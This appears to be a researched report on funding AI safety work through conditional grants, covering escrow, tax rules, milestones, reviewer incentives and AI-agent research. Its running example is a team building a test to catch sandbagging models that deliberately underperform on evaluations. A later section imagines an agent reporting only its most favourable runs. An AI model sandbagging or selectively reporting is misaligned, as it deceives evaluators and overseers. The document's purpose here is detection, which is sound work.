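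Escrow would have given the Future Fund's grantees only limited protection. If the fund had put each grant in escrow at signing, grantees would have been safe from a change of mind, and safer from a donor that had simply overspent. But FTX paid for its gifts partly from accounts that mixed customers' money with its own. A deposit into escrow is itself a transfer, so the trustee could probably have challenged any deposit made in the two years before the bankruptcy. The unspent money would also have been easier to recover than money already spent on salaries. A grantee therefore needs to know where the donor's money comes from as well as who holds it.

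### US accounting and tax rules

ASU 2018-08, a 2018 update by the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting standards, made a barrier part of the test for a conditional gift. Clawback meets the other half of the test because it gives the donor what BDO's *FASB Clarifies Not-for-Profit Grant and Contributions Accounting* calls a right of return. Tranches paid from the donor's own account meet it through a right of release.

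To decide whether a term is a barrier, accountants look at whether it sets a measurable target, how far it limits the recipient's discretion over the work, and whether it relates to the purpose of the agreement, according to the accounting firm SingerLewak. The 80% detection rate would almost certainly qualify, but a duty to send an annual report probably would not. If the donor pays in advance, the team has to record the money as a liability until it has substantially met the conditions, according to GBQ, another accounting firm. A team holding a $600,000 advance would therefore have plenty of cash, but its balance sheet might look weak to its next funder. Before applying these rules, accountants have to decide whether each side directly receives something of equal value, according to KPMG's *FASB clarifies how NFPs and others account for grants*. If the donor wanted the sandbagging test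 for its own use, the payment might be a purchase rather than a grant.

Tax law matters most when the donor is a private foundation, usually a charity funded by one person, family or company. Each year a grant-making foundation must generally distribute at least 5% of the value of its investments, and it has until the end of the following tax year to do so, according to CLA's *Essential Tax Guidelines for Managing a Grant-Making Private Foundation*. Normally only money it has paid out counts. If a foundation with $100 million in investments pays out $4.4 million and promises another $600,000 when a milestone is met, it is $600,000 short of its $5 million minimum until it makes that payment. The extra year is long enough for a twelve-month project but not for a three-year one.

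A foundation can sometimes count the money early through a "set-aside". It must satisfy the IRS, the US tax authority, that it will actually pay the amount for a specific project within 60 months. It must also pass one of two tests:

- Under the IRS's *Suitability test*, the foundation shows that a set-aside would serve the project better than immediate payment, for example because the project needs long-term or matching grants. The IRS can extend the 60 months for good cause.
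- Under the IRS's *Cash distribution test*, the project must run past the end of the tax year and the foundation must pay out certain minimum amounts in cash. It doesn't need approval in advance, which may suit new foundations.

The IRS has approved set-asides for projects that resemble conditional grants. Ezel's *IRS approves a private foundation's set-aside to fund a foreign cancer hospital* describes a foundation that planned to release money through its own company as builders reached construction milestones. In *Private Letter Ruling 201627005* (2016), a foundation wanted to reduce the student debt of science and technology workers who stayed in one state for ten years. The foundation argued that borrowers and lenders needed confidence that the money would still be there, which is also the main argument for escrow. Neither ruling is a precedent for other foundations.

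A conditional grant doesn't fit these rules well, because the foundation has to show that it will pay and the condition means it might not. The foundation might get around this by committing the money to the project instead of the team, so that a second team could try if the first failed.

When a foundation makes a grant to a company, or to any other recipient that isn't a public charity, it must also exercise "expenditure responsibility" or pay a tax on the grant. The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* requires the foundation to make sure the recipient spends the grant solely on its stated purpose, get full reports on the spending, and report to the IRS. The purpose must also be charitable. A foundation that paid an AI developer for passing a safety test would therefore have to track how the company spent the money. This makes it harder to simply reward good conduct than to fund a specific piece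 of safety research. Most established AI safety nonprofits are public charities, so foundations can fund them without this duty.

Many donors give through a donor-advised fund instead, which is an account at a public charity. The donor takes the tax deduction when the money goes in and then recommends grants, but the charity owns the money. The charity would therefore sign the escrow instructions, and a donor who wanted milestones would first have to find a charity willing to administer them. The 5% rule does not apply to these accounts, so the charity can hold money until a milestone is met without a set-aside. Grants to companies still need expenditure responsibility, and an individual researcher would usually have to receive the money through an organisation, because the law taxes grants from these funds to individuals.

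### Escrow run by software

A smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together), can hold and release the money instead of a bank. The donor sends the program $600,000 in a digital currency. If the reviewer sends an approval signed with a secret digital key before the deadline, the program pays the team. Otherwise it returns the money to the donor. If the program is written so that nobody can change it, the donor can't withdraw early and nobody has to trust a bank. However, an error in the code is then also hard to undo, and a currency with an unstable price would bring back the risk that escrow was supposed to remove.

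A smart contract can check the date, the balance and the signature because all three are on the ledger, but it cannot check whether the reviewer ran the test properly or took a bribe. Project Catalyst, which funds work on the Cardano blockchain and pays by milestone, has the same limitation. A funded team sets out its milestones and submits evidence for each, and human reviewers must approve it before the next payment.

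Software could do more of the checking if the milestone were a computation, such as a score on a fixed set of models. But the sandbagging team must not see the models in advance, and anyone can read what is stored on a public blockchain. Someone would still have to choose the models, keep them secret and report the score.

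## Milestones: dividing a project into stages that trigger payment

An escrow holder will pay when the team meets a milestone named in the contract, even if the milestone is useless. The donor and the team therefore have to agree on what each milestone tests, how many there should be, and what happens when the team misses one.

### What a milestone tests

A milestone can test whether the team has spent money, carried out an activity, produced something, or changed something outside the project. Here is an example of each for the sandbagging team.

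| Type | Example | Who bears the risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | The team has spent $200,000 on salaries and computing | The donor, almost entirely, because the team gets paid whether or not the money bought anything useful |
| Activity | The team has trained forty models to underperform and run its test on each | The donor bears the risk that the activity leads nowhere, and the team only the risk of falling behind schedule |
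| Output | The published test catches 80% of the sandbagging models in the hidden collection | The team bears the risk that its method doesn't work, and the donor the risk that nobody uses it |
| Outcome | Two large AI developers run the test before every release | The team, almost entirely, including the risk that the developers aren't interested |

A team that carries more risk will want more money. If the work costs $400,000 and has a one-in-four chance of leading the developers to adopt the test, the donor would have to promise $1.6 million on adoption for the team to break even on average. Even then, a small nonprofit could easily go bankrupt before one of its tests was adopted. For research, an output milestone is usually the best compromise, because the result depends mostly on the team's own work and a reviewer can check it.

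The US procurement rule *32.1002 Bases for performance-based payments* allows the government to pay contractors for performance measured by objective methods, for defined events and for other quantifiable results, but it does not list spending. A spending milestone can still make sense when the purpose of the grant is to buy something, such as a computing cluster that several universities will share.

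### Writing the completion criteria

If a milestone only requires a test to catch at least 80% of the sandbagging models, a test that labels every model a sandbagger would pass. The contract also needs to limit false positives, for example by allowing the test to wrongly flag at most 5% of the honest models in the collection.

The size of the collection matters too. Suppose the team's test really catches 70% of sandbagging models. If the hidden collection contains only twenty of them, the test will reach 80% by luck about 24% of the time. With a hundred, the chance is under 2%. The contract should also state what counts as a sandbagging model, how much computing power the reviewer will use, what code and instructions the team must hand over, and whether the team may fix a bug and try again. One way to check the wording is to ask whether two reviewers working independently would reach the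 same answer.

A single threshold also makes the whole $600,000 depend on the difference between 79% and 80%. The donor could instead pay on a scale, starting at $300,000 for a detection rate of 60% and adding $15,000 for each further percentage point up to 80%. A small error by the reviewer would then cost either side thousands of dollars instead of the whole tranche. The bank holding the escrow can apply the scale as easily as a pass-or-fail rule, because the reviewer's certificate only has to state the score.

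Research plans change, so criteria written at the start for a stage two years away will probably be wrong. The two sides could leave the later criteria rough and fill them in at the preceding milestone. However, this weakens the promise to the team, since the donor could later set an unreasonable target.

### Few large milestones or many small ones

Splitting a project into stages means the team waits for less money at a time. In the earlier example where superficial work passed 30% of the time, an honest team was $267,000 short before the single gate. With two equal stages, each with its own gate, the team would be $133,000 short before the first gate. If the team passed, the first payment would cover the gap in the second stage. This assumes that a reviewer can judge half a project as accurately as a whole one, which is often untrue of research.

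More gates also mean more chances for a reviewer to make a mistake. An honest team that passes each gate 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of passing ten in a row. How much this matters depends on what the gate decides:

- **A gate that sets pay** costs the team one tranche if it fails, and the project carries on. With ten such gates, an honest team loses 10% of the withheld money on average, the same as with one.
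- **A gate that decides whether to continue** ends the project if the team fails. Ten of these would stop almost two-thirds of honest teams.

A donor who wants frequent milestones should therefore let most of them affect only pay. Frequent milestones also take up more of reviewers' time. And because a team can't finish much in a month, monthly milestones tend to become activity milestones, even if the contract calls them something else.

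### The option to stop

A gate that can end the project is useful even if the team is completely honest, because the idea may turn out not to work. Suppose a project costs $1 million and has a 40% chance of producing something the donor values at $2 million. Otherwise it produces nothing. If the donor funds it all at once, the expected result is a loss:

0.4 × $2,000,000 − $1,000,000 = −$200,000.

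Now suppose that the first $300,000 of work reveals whether the idea is any good. The donor pays the other $700,000 only if it is, and expects to gain:

0.4 × ($2,000,000 − $700,000) − $300,000 = $220,000.

The project and its odds are the same, so the whole improvement comes from not spending $700,000 in the 60% of cases where it would be wasted.

*Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) gives a more extreme example from venture capital. A startup needs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion, so backing it outright loses $1 million on average. Suppose an experiment has a 10% chance of good news, which would raise the startup's chance of success to 10%. Bad news would mean certain failure. An investor who funds the startup only after good news could pay up to $8.9 million for the experiment without losing money on average.

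They also report that investors are poor at predicting success. At one successful US venture capital firm, the scores partners gave startups when the firm first invested had a correlation of only 0.1 with how the startups turned out. The scores cover only the deals the firm chose to fund, so they don't show how well it rejected bad ones. Still, if grantmakers are no better at ranking the projects they approve, an early test of those projects is very useful.

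The value of being able to stop early depends on how soon the answer comes and how reliable it is. In the $1 million project, each extra $100,000 spent before the answer arrives lowers the expected gain by $60,000. If the donor has to spend more than $667,000 to find out, the project isn't worth starting. If the first stage gives the right answer 80% of the time instead of always, the expected gain falls from $220,000 to $32,000. Below about 77% accuracy, the project has an expected loss.

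The donor may also be unable to pay for the next stage. A 10% chance of this after a good result reduces the expected gain to $168,000. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf describe how venture investors protect startups from this risk by giving them more money at the start, which gives up some of the option to stop. Escrow avoids that trade-off because the $700,000 is safe, but the team can't spend it until the project passes the gate.

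Staging may also change which problems get funded. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that investors move towards fields where early tests are cheap, regardless of where the need is greatest, and suggest this is one reason mobile apps attracted plenty of capital while biotech and clean energy struggled. AI safety donors who staged all their grants might favour evaluation tools, which a team can try out in weeks, over theoretical work whose value may not be clear for years.

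The result of the first stage should decide only whether the project continues. Payment for that stage should depend on whether the team ran a proper test. If the team does careful work for $300,000 and finds that the idea fails, the donor has received what it paid for. If reporting that failure lost the team money, it would have a good reason not to report it.

### When only the team can see its progress

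The option to stop is worth much less if the donor has to take the team's word for how the first stage went. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) studies a project that needs two breakthroughs in sequence. Everyone can see the second, which completes the project, but only the team can see the first, and nobody else can check a claim to have made it. The team can also secretly divert the funding to something it prefers, such as a pet project, but has no chance of a breakthrough while it does.

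A single deadline works badly for a project that needs two breakthroughs. As the deadline approaches, a team that hasn't made the first has almost no chance of making both, so it gives up and diverts the remaining funding. If the donor could see the team's progress, it could set a separate deadline for the first breakthrough and stop funding a team that missed it. But if the donor has to rely on the team's report, a team about to lose its funding will claim a breakthrough even if it hasn't made one.

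One solution is to pay a team that admits it has made no progress as much as it could have gained by lying. Green and Taylor's best contract improves on this by also keeping that team working. The donor guarantees funding up to a "soft deadline" and then asks for a report. A team that reports the breakthrough gets a fixed, fairly short time to finish, while one that reports no progress goes on probation, during which the donor may end the project at random. If the team reports a breakthrough during probation, it gets the same fixed time to finish.

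Suppose each breakthrough takes a year of honest work on average, the project costs $500,000 a year, finishing it is worth $2.5 million, and diverting the money is worth $100,000 a year to the team. Under Green and Taylor's formulas, the soft deadline is then 33 months, by which time about 94% of honest teams will have made the first breakthrough. A team that reports that breakthrough gets another 19 months. While a team is on probation, the donor has about a 5% chance each month of ending the project.

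These odds remove the reason to lie. A team with no breakthrough would gain about $156,000 by claiming one and diverting funding for 19 months, but it would gain the same by staying honest and working through probation. A team that has made the breakthrough will probably finish within 19 months, so it would rather report it than risk random termination.

A foundation seems unlikely to tell a research team that it will decide at random each month whether to end the team's funding. Green and Taylor know of no funder that explicitly sets random deadlines, although they note that a donor could instead secretly draw a single end date. They see something similar in the vague penalties for late progress reports at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and National Science Foundation. The resemblance is loose, because their contract requires the donor to commit to particular odds, which a vague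 policy doesn't do. The more practical lesson is that a donor who can't check progress should be lenient about the first missed deadline.

They also conclude that dividing a project into two stages is better for the donor than leaving it as one, even if only the team knows when the first stage ends. Making the first stage moderately harder than the second helps. Requiring a little paperwork to report progress also helps, because it makes a false report less attractive, and many honest teams will finish before they have to file one. Feng, Westerfield and colleagues consider projects that suffer late setbacks. In their model, the sponsor chooses at random between cancelling and extending, so a project can run far over schedule and still be cancelled.

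Green and Taylor assume that everyone knows the project is worth finishing, that the donor keeps its promises and that nobody can audit the first stage. If a verifier could confirm the first breakthrough, the donor could go back to firm deadlines. Soft deadlines therefore suit stages that no reviewer can check, such as the early theoretical work on a new way to detect sandbagging.

### Whether to pay for reported findings

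Often the team's private information is about whether the idea is good. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, models this case and concludes that the donor should pay nothing for reported findings. In the model, neither the donor nor the team knows at the start whether the idea is good. Work may lead to a success that everyone can see, which ends the project. It may also lead to a finding that only the team can see, such as a promising early result. Such a finding proves that the idea is good but has no value in itself.

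If one unit of money in Li's main example is $100,000, each period of work costs the team $100,000 and a success is worth $800,000 to the donor. The idea has a 75% chance of being good. In each period, a good idea has a 50% chance of succeeding and a bad one has a 10% chance. A good idea also has a 10% chance per period of producing the finding.

If the donor could see the finding, it would offer $368,000 for a success in any of the first three periods, but cut the offer to $200,000 once the finding arrived. The lower offer would still keep the team going, because a team that knows its idea is good expects to earn $100,000 per period, which covers its costs. Without a finding, the project would stop after three periods.

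When only the team can see the finding, reporting it would lower the team's bonus by $168,000, so the team would keep quiet and go on working for the higher amount. To get an honest report, the donor has to make reporting at least as profitable as silence, which uses up the money the report would have saved.

Li proves that no scheme serves the donor better than announcing one schedule of bonuses at the start and ignoring reports. In the example, a success earns $357,000 in the first period, $361,000 in the second, $368,000 in the third and $200,000 after that. A team with a finding is willing to continue at the lower rate, but a team without one stops, because by then it puts its chance of success in the next period at about 21%. The bonuses rise at first because an early finding gives the team more periods to work for high bonuses with good odds. This extra incentive to work hard fades,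 so the bonuses have to increase to make up for it.

The same schedule is still best even if the team can prove its findings and so can't fake them. This is a problem for conditional grants, because a verifier who checks only what the team submits can catch false claims but can't tell when the team withholds a finding. To gain anything from the findings, the donor would need someone who sees them as they arrive, perhaps by reading the experiment logs.

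Researchers both hide results and exaggerate them. Li cites a 1997 survey in which 19.8% of life-science faculty said they had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Green and Taylor cite a 2006 survey in which 86% of software practitioners had come across false reports, most often in estimates and status updates. The surveys weren't about milestone payments, so they show only that both problems are common.

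Li assumes that donor and team are neutral about risk, that the team can never owe the donor money, that a contract can depend on success, that a finding is conclusive good news, and that the donor sticks to the schedule. The result changes or weakens when some of these fail:

- If only the team can see a success, it may hold the success back until the bonus peaks. When waiting costs nothing, the best schedule never rises, though it still ignores reports.
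- If a finding is encouraging but not conclusive, the team continues to learn after it, and reports may be useful to the donor. Li has no general solution for this case, but proves that the benefit of using reports disappears as findings become close to conclusive.
- If a finding is bad news, stopping is the right response and silence is a good sign, the donor can pay bonuses that just cover the team's costs, and the team has no reason to hide anything. But if even a bad idea is worth pursuing, a team may fake bad news to get the higher bonuses that would keep it working.
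- If the donor can't commit, it will cut the bonus as soon as it hears of a finding. In some cases, teams then never report one.

The schedule pays nothing until the project succeeds, which is its most unrealistic feature for a small AI safety nonprofit. The sandbagging team would need another source of money for salaries, so a donor would have to cover its running costs and use the schedule only for a bonus. The model also works only if a contract can define success, which is not possible for most governance work.

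Li cites the NIH as a real funder that works in a similar way. The NIH uses annual progress reports to decide whether a project continues, but it normally sets each year's amount when it first makes the award.

Reports are essential in Green and Taylor's model but worthless in Li's because they convey different information. In Green and Taylor's model, the first breakthrough is a necessary step and a stuck team benefits from staying funded, so the report helps the donor decide how much longer to pay. In Li's model, the finding only reveals whether to carry on, and an idle team gains nothing. But neither model supports paying a bonus for a claim of progress that nobody can check. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* notes that other models of staged projects with a single agent also pay only at the end.

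### Why exploration needs room for early failure

Milestones also influence which methods a team tries. Suppose a team can earn $500,000 for each of two yearly milestones. Its familiar method meets a milestone 50% of the time. A new method has a 50% chance of working at all, and if it works, it meets a milestone 80% of the time. The new method therefore has only a 40% chance of meeting the first milestone, but meeting it would show that the method works.

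If the team tries the new method first and goes back to the familiar one after a failure, it can expect $510,000 over the two years, compared with $500,000 from the familiar method alone. But if missing the first milestone ends the grant, it can expect only $360,000 from the new method and $375,000 from the familiar one, which is enough to make the team choose the familiar method.

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, works out how to pay someone who can shirk, use a familiar method or explore a new one. To encourage exploration, the best contract pays nothing for early success, tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. In the example, the donor could pay $1 million for meeting both milestones, $300,000 for missing the first and meeting the second, and nothing otherwise. The team would then expect $410,000 from trying the new method and $325,000 from using the familiar one.

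Under these terms, a team that succeeds and then fails earns less than one that fails and then succeeds. Early success is more likely with the familiar method, so paying for it would encourage teams to play safe. Meeting both milestones is more likely with the new method, at 32% against 25%. When a new method is very likely to fail at first, Manso's contract may even pay for early failure, because failure is then the best evidence that the team explored. It must also offer a large reward for later success, since a team could fail by doing nothing.

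In Manso's model, the threat of ending the grant discourages both shirking and exploration, so its value depends on whether the donor should worry more about shirking or about too little exploration. The donor also has to commit for the long term, because a series of short contracts either costs more or can't encourage exploration at all. Putting the second year's money in escrow at the start would be one way to make that commitment. If the donor learns how the first year went before the team does, it has to tell the team, because the team can't otherwise know whether to change methods.

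The model has only two periods and two possible results, and Manso accepts that a very large early success might deserve a reward if the model allowed for such a success. He cites two studies that give the main idea some support. In his laboratory experiment with Ederer, pay that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success encouraged innovation, and a study of funding policies for scientists found a similar effect.

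Declaring that failure is acceptable may not be enough to make a team take risks. Manso describes a team at Bank of America that tested new services in 25 branches and had a target failure rate of 30%. In its first year, only 10% of its experiments failed. The team's leader said they were trying to win over the rest of the bank and feared that too many failures would count against them. An AI safety team hoping for its next grant might be just as cautious, even if its contract allows failure.

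Tolerating failure can also make the donor more cautious. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* that investors who commit to tolerating early failure choose less radical projects, because they can no longer stop funding the ones that go wrong. For example, a donor who promised full funding for the $1 million project with a 40% chance of success would expect to lose $200,000, and so probably wouldn't fund it at all.

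The donor can avoid much of this by supporting the team for a while after ending the project. For example, it could promise the team $100,000 for a few months' salaries if the first stage shows that the idea doesn't work. The team would then have less reason to avoid risky ideas or hide bad results. The promise would cost the donor $60,000 on average, leaving $160,000 of the expected gain from being able to stop.

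## Verification: what an independent check can and cannot establish

A donor and a team may both know that a project went badly and still be unable to prove it to anyone else. Economists who study contracts call a fact observable if both parties can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to an outsider who can enforce payment. Suppose the sandbagging team's test catches 80% of the hidden models but takes a month to set up for each new one. The donor can see that nobody will use it, and the team agrees. But the contract requires only the 80%, so the donor owes the $600,000.

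Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes a power plant that builds next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but there are too many possible impurities to list in the contract. Ten years later, the impurity that matters turns out to be ash, and the mine may be within its rights to keep supplying ashy coal. Hart also describes contracts for private prisons that cover food, hygiene and health care but say too little about staff quality. The company can then save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards.

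Research is especially hard to put in a contract. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for Hart and Holmström's Nobel prize, gives the example of a researcher hired to develop a new technology. It may be impossible to specify the invention in advance or to verify its quality afterwards.

Whether a fact is verifiable also depends on how much money is at stake. In contract theory, as *Harnessing Litigation by Contract Design* explains, a fact is nonverifiable when proving it to a court would cost more than it is worth in the contract. If it takes $50,000 of reviewers' time to establish that a test is sound, soundness can be a condition for a $600,000 tranche but not for a $40,000 one. Companies still often sign contracts with vague terms such as "best efforts", which, according to the paper's published version, *Anticipating Litigation in Contract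 Design*, leave the choice of evidence until there is a dispute. A grant that required a "useful" test would leave that choice to the reviewer, so the team would have to trust the reviewer's judgment before starting work.

In theory, the two parties can make an observable fact verifiable by betting on it. Hart describes a scheme by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole in which the mine's manager declares what the coal costs to produce. If the plant thinks the true cost is lower, it can challenge the declaration, and the manager pays a large fine to a third party. The manager then gets an offer to sell at a price halfway between the declared cost and the plant's figure. A manager who had lied would accept, because the price is still above the true cost, and the plant would collect the fine. An honest one would refuse, and the plant would have to pay a fine. Hart knows of no contract that uses such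 a scheme, and a four-person nonprofit couldn't afford the fines, so AI safety donors will have to rely on reviewers.

### Four kinds of check

The costs below are rough guesses for a project the size of the sandbagging team's.

| Check | What the verifier does | Likely cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Reads the paper, invoices and experiment logs | Hours | The team wrote most of them |
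| Direct measurement | Tries the product on material the team has never seen | Days to weeks, mostly spent preparing the material | It covers only what the contract said to measure |
| Rerunning | Repeats the team's analysis or experiment | Hours if the code works, months if the experiment has to start again | A bad method gives the same wrong answer twice |
| Expert judgement | Decides whether the work is sound and important | Days of a scarce specialist's time | Experts disagree |

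Direct measurement is usually the most reliable way to answer a narrow question, followed by rerunning the work, asking an expert and reading documents. But only an expert can answer the broader question of whether the work was worth doing. Documents alone are weak evidence, which is also a problem for checks on AI developers' conduct.

A verifier often can't rerun an analysis because the data aren't available. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) examined a random sample of 600 papers and found available data for only 144. Of 143 papers that the project could check, 54% had results that were reproduced precisely and 74% had results that were reproduced at least approximately. Papers in journals that require data sharing did better. A donor can go further than a journal by refusing to pay until the team hands over its code, data and logs.

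Checking by hand also takes a lot of people. *PaperRepro* (2026) cites a project that needed 347 researchers to reproduce 110 social science papers.

Repeating an experiment with new data is a tougher test, but the outcome depends heavily on how success is defined. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 274 published claims and judged the results by thirteen methods. The success rate ranged from 29% by the strictest method to 75% by the most generous. A contract that pays "if the result replicates" therefore needs to specify how replication will be judged.

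### Checking four safety deliverables

A benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models, is the easiest of the four to check. The reviewer can run it on several models, compare the scores with the team's, and check a sample of the answers for errors. If 5% of the answers are wrong, checking fifty at random gives a 92% chance of finding at least one error. Establishing that the benchmark measures what its name suggests is much harder. A model might do badly on a "deception" benchmark because it misunderstood the questions, and a specialist would have to read the transcripts to find out.

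Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model. Suppose a team claims that a certain pattern of internal activity makes models sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. Rerunning the code would confirm the team's numbers but not its explanation. For a better test, the reviewer could suppress the pattern in models the team has never seen, and suppress random patterns of the same size for comparison. If the models' scores recover only when the claimed pattern is suppressed, that pattern probably matters. It might still do something other than what the team thinks, so an expert has to judge whether the experiment rules out the obvious alternatives. The reviewer also needs access to the models' internals, which is easy to get for openly released models but not for most commercial ones.

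For a policy report, a verifier can use documents to confirm that the team published it, that its sources exist and that its figures match them. None of this shows that the advice is good. Experts will disagree about the quality of the advice partly because they disagree about policy, and a reviewer who wants to slow down AI development may mark down a report that argues against doing so. The donor could appoint a panel with mixed views and ask a narrower question, such as whether the report answers the best objections to its proposal. The donor might do better to pay for the report unconditionally and use its quality to decide on the next grant. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that when pay for performance is hard to write into a contract, giving the right person the power to decide can substitute for it.

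A negative result is the hardest to check, because the paper can look the same whether the idea doesn't work or the team didn't try. The number of models tested helps the reviewer judge which is more likely. If a method catches 30% of sandbagging models, a test on five of them will catch none 17% of the time. With twenty models, the chance is less than 0.1%. The reviewer can also plant an obvious sandbagger that any competent version of the method should catch. If the team's version misses it, the team has shown only that its own attempt failed.

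Reviewers have little practice with negative results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an estimate that over 85% of published results are positive, and suggests that human and AI reviewers may both have a poor sense of what failure looks like. Nobody has yet tested whether showing them more failures would help.

### What a wrong answer costs

In the example of the option to stop, where a $1 million project had a 40% chance of producing something worth $2 million, the expected gain fell from $220,000 to $32,000 if the first stage gave the right answer only 80% of the time. A reviewer with that accuracy wrongly passes 20% of bad projects and wrongly stops 20% of good ones, so the expected gain is

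0.4 × 0.8 × $1,300,000 − 0.6 × 0.2 × $700,000 − $300,000 = $32,000.

If the review costs $50,000, the donor expects to lose $18,000.

Each false fail costs the donor $1.3 million, which is the $2 million it would have gained minus the $700,000 it didn't spend. Each false pass wastes $700,000. Although good projects are less common than bad ones here, false fails reduce the expected gain by $104,000, compared with $84,000 for false passes. A reviewer may worry more about false passes, because a project that passes and then turns out badly is embarrassing, whereas nobody finds out what a stopped project would have achieved.

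The review fee matters less for bigger projects. If a project were ten times the size with the same odds, the donor could pay the same $50,000 and still expect to gain $270,000. The break-even size is about $1.6 million, which is more than many small AI safety teams would ask for.

Hiring more reviewers helps only if their fees are low. If three reviewers vote and their mistakes are unrelated, the error rate falls from 20% to about 10% and the expected gain rises to $122,000 before fees. Three fees of $50,000 would exceed that gain, but three fees of $20,000 would leave $62,000. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because reviewers who share a background tend to make the same mistakes.

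Giving every failed team a second review can leave honest teams with less money before the gate. In the earlier example of payment at a gate, honest work passed 90% of the time and superficial work 30%, so the donor had to hold back $667,000. If every team that failed could ask for a fresh review, honest work would pass 99% of the time, but superficial work would pass 51%. The donor would then have to hold back $833,000, and the honest team's shortfall before the gate would grow from $267,000 to $433,000. It would be better to allow an appeal only when the team can point to a specific mistake in the review, such as the wrong settings.

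### Who chooses and pays the verifier

These error rates apply to reviewers who are trying to get the answer right. The best evidence on what happens when they aren't comes from Gujarat, India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they choose and pay. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

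Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to do the work properly. Plants under the old rules reported paying about $480 on average, less than a full set of measurements would cost.
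- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants just under the limit, while back-checks found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

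The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain this, because some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The plants also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. Capping a few extreme readings in the comparison group lowers that estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

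Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They suspect that some wouldn't work alone. For example, a plant that chose its own auditor could look for a lenient one even if a central fund paid for the audit. There is some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, because the pollution levels they reported jumped when it began.

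A group of AI safety donors could copy most of this by funding a shared pool of reviewers, paying them a flat fee and assigning them at random among those qualified. Neither the team nor the donor would choose the reviewer, since the donor may also gain from a wrongly failed milestone if the unspent money is returned. The main obstacle is that the field is small, so a reviewer who understands sandbagging may be the team's former colleague, its competitor or its next job applicant. US fusion officials had to deal with similar conflicts of interest among their reviewers.

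Back-checks suit reviewers better than grantees. An auditor in Gujarat could lose work at many plants and future business, while a team with one grant can lose only that grant. Suppose the donor fully reviews one grant in five and pays the rest without checking. Honest work always passes a full review, and superficial work passes 10% of the time. Superficial work then lowers a team's chance of being paid by only 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the donor would have to hold back $2.2 million to stop a team from cutting corners to save $400,000. It makes more sense to review every large milestone once and recheck a fifth of the reviews.

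Back-checks also need a right answer to compare the first result with. A second visit to a chimney shows whether the first auditor lied, and a second run of the sandbagging test would do the same for the first tester, but a second opinion on a policy report shows only whether two people agree.

### Research by AI agents

AI agents can now run experiments and write them up, so a reviewer may receive a polished paper about work that no person watched. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, argue that reviewers cannot find some faults in such research from the output alone. They imagine two studies that submit identical files, both missing an item that one study's approved plan required and the other's made optional. A reviewer who sees only the files, however skilled, has to treat the two studies alike, and so will misjudge one of them or decline to answer.

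For example, the sandbagging team might plan to train forty models, have an agent run the experiments, and report only the thirty where the test did best. Nothing in the paper would look wrong. Waks and Glocker propose a "study contract" that records the question, the data, the planned runs and the claims the study may make. Software then compares the contract with a record of what the agent ran, kept where the agent can't edit it. Because research plans change, the contract also sets out which changes the agent may make without asking.

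Their test of the idea was very small. They wrote eight pairs of study packages themselves, each pair with one clean version and one containing a planted fault. Software that had the approved plan caught all eight faults and passed all eight clean versions. They also showed each package, without the plan, to 18 AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For six of the faults, such as a claim that went beyond the evidence, at least 16 of the 18 models noticed the problem. Only two noticed a missing description of how the data had been split, and only one noticed a missing results file.

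The comparison also favored the software, which had a rule written for the specific fault in each package. The models were told not to treat missing evidence as a defect and to abstain if they couldn't tell. No model declared a faulty package clean. The models didn't see the approved plan, so the test can't show whether an AI reviewer with the plan would do as well as the software. The argument about identical files doesn't depend on this test.

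A conditional grant already comes with a written agreement, which the donor can give to the reviewer. The agreement should list the planned experiments, and the record of what the team ran should come from the computing provider if possible. Comparing the two would establish whether the team did what it promised, but not whether its conclusions are correct.

### Whether AI reviewers make checking cheaper

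AI has made rerunning code much cheaper. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 221 results from 54 papers, giving them each paper's data and code. Anthropic's Claude Code reproduced 93% of the results, and every result in 78% of the papers. OpenAI's Codex reproduced 62% of the results, and every result in 36% of the papers. In 2024, the best agent scored 19% on the hardest part of a similar benchmark. Both companies have released stronger models since the 2026 paper's test.

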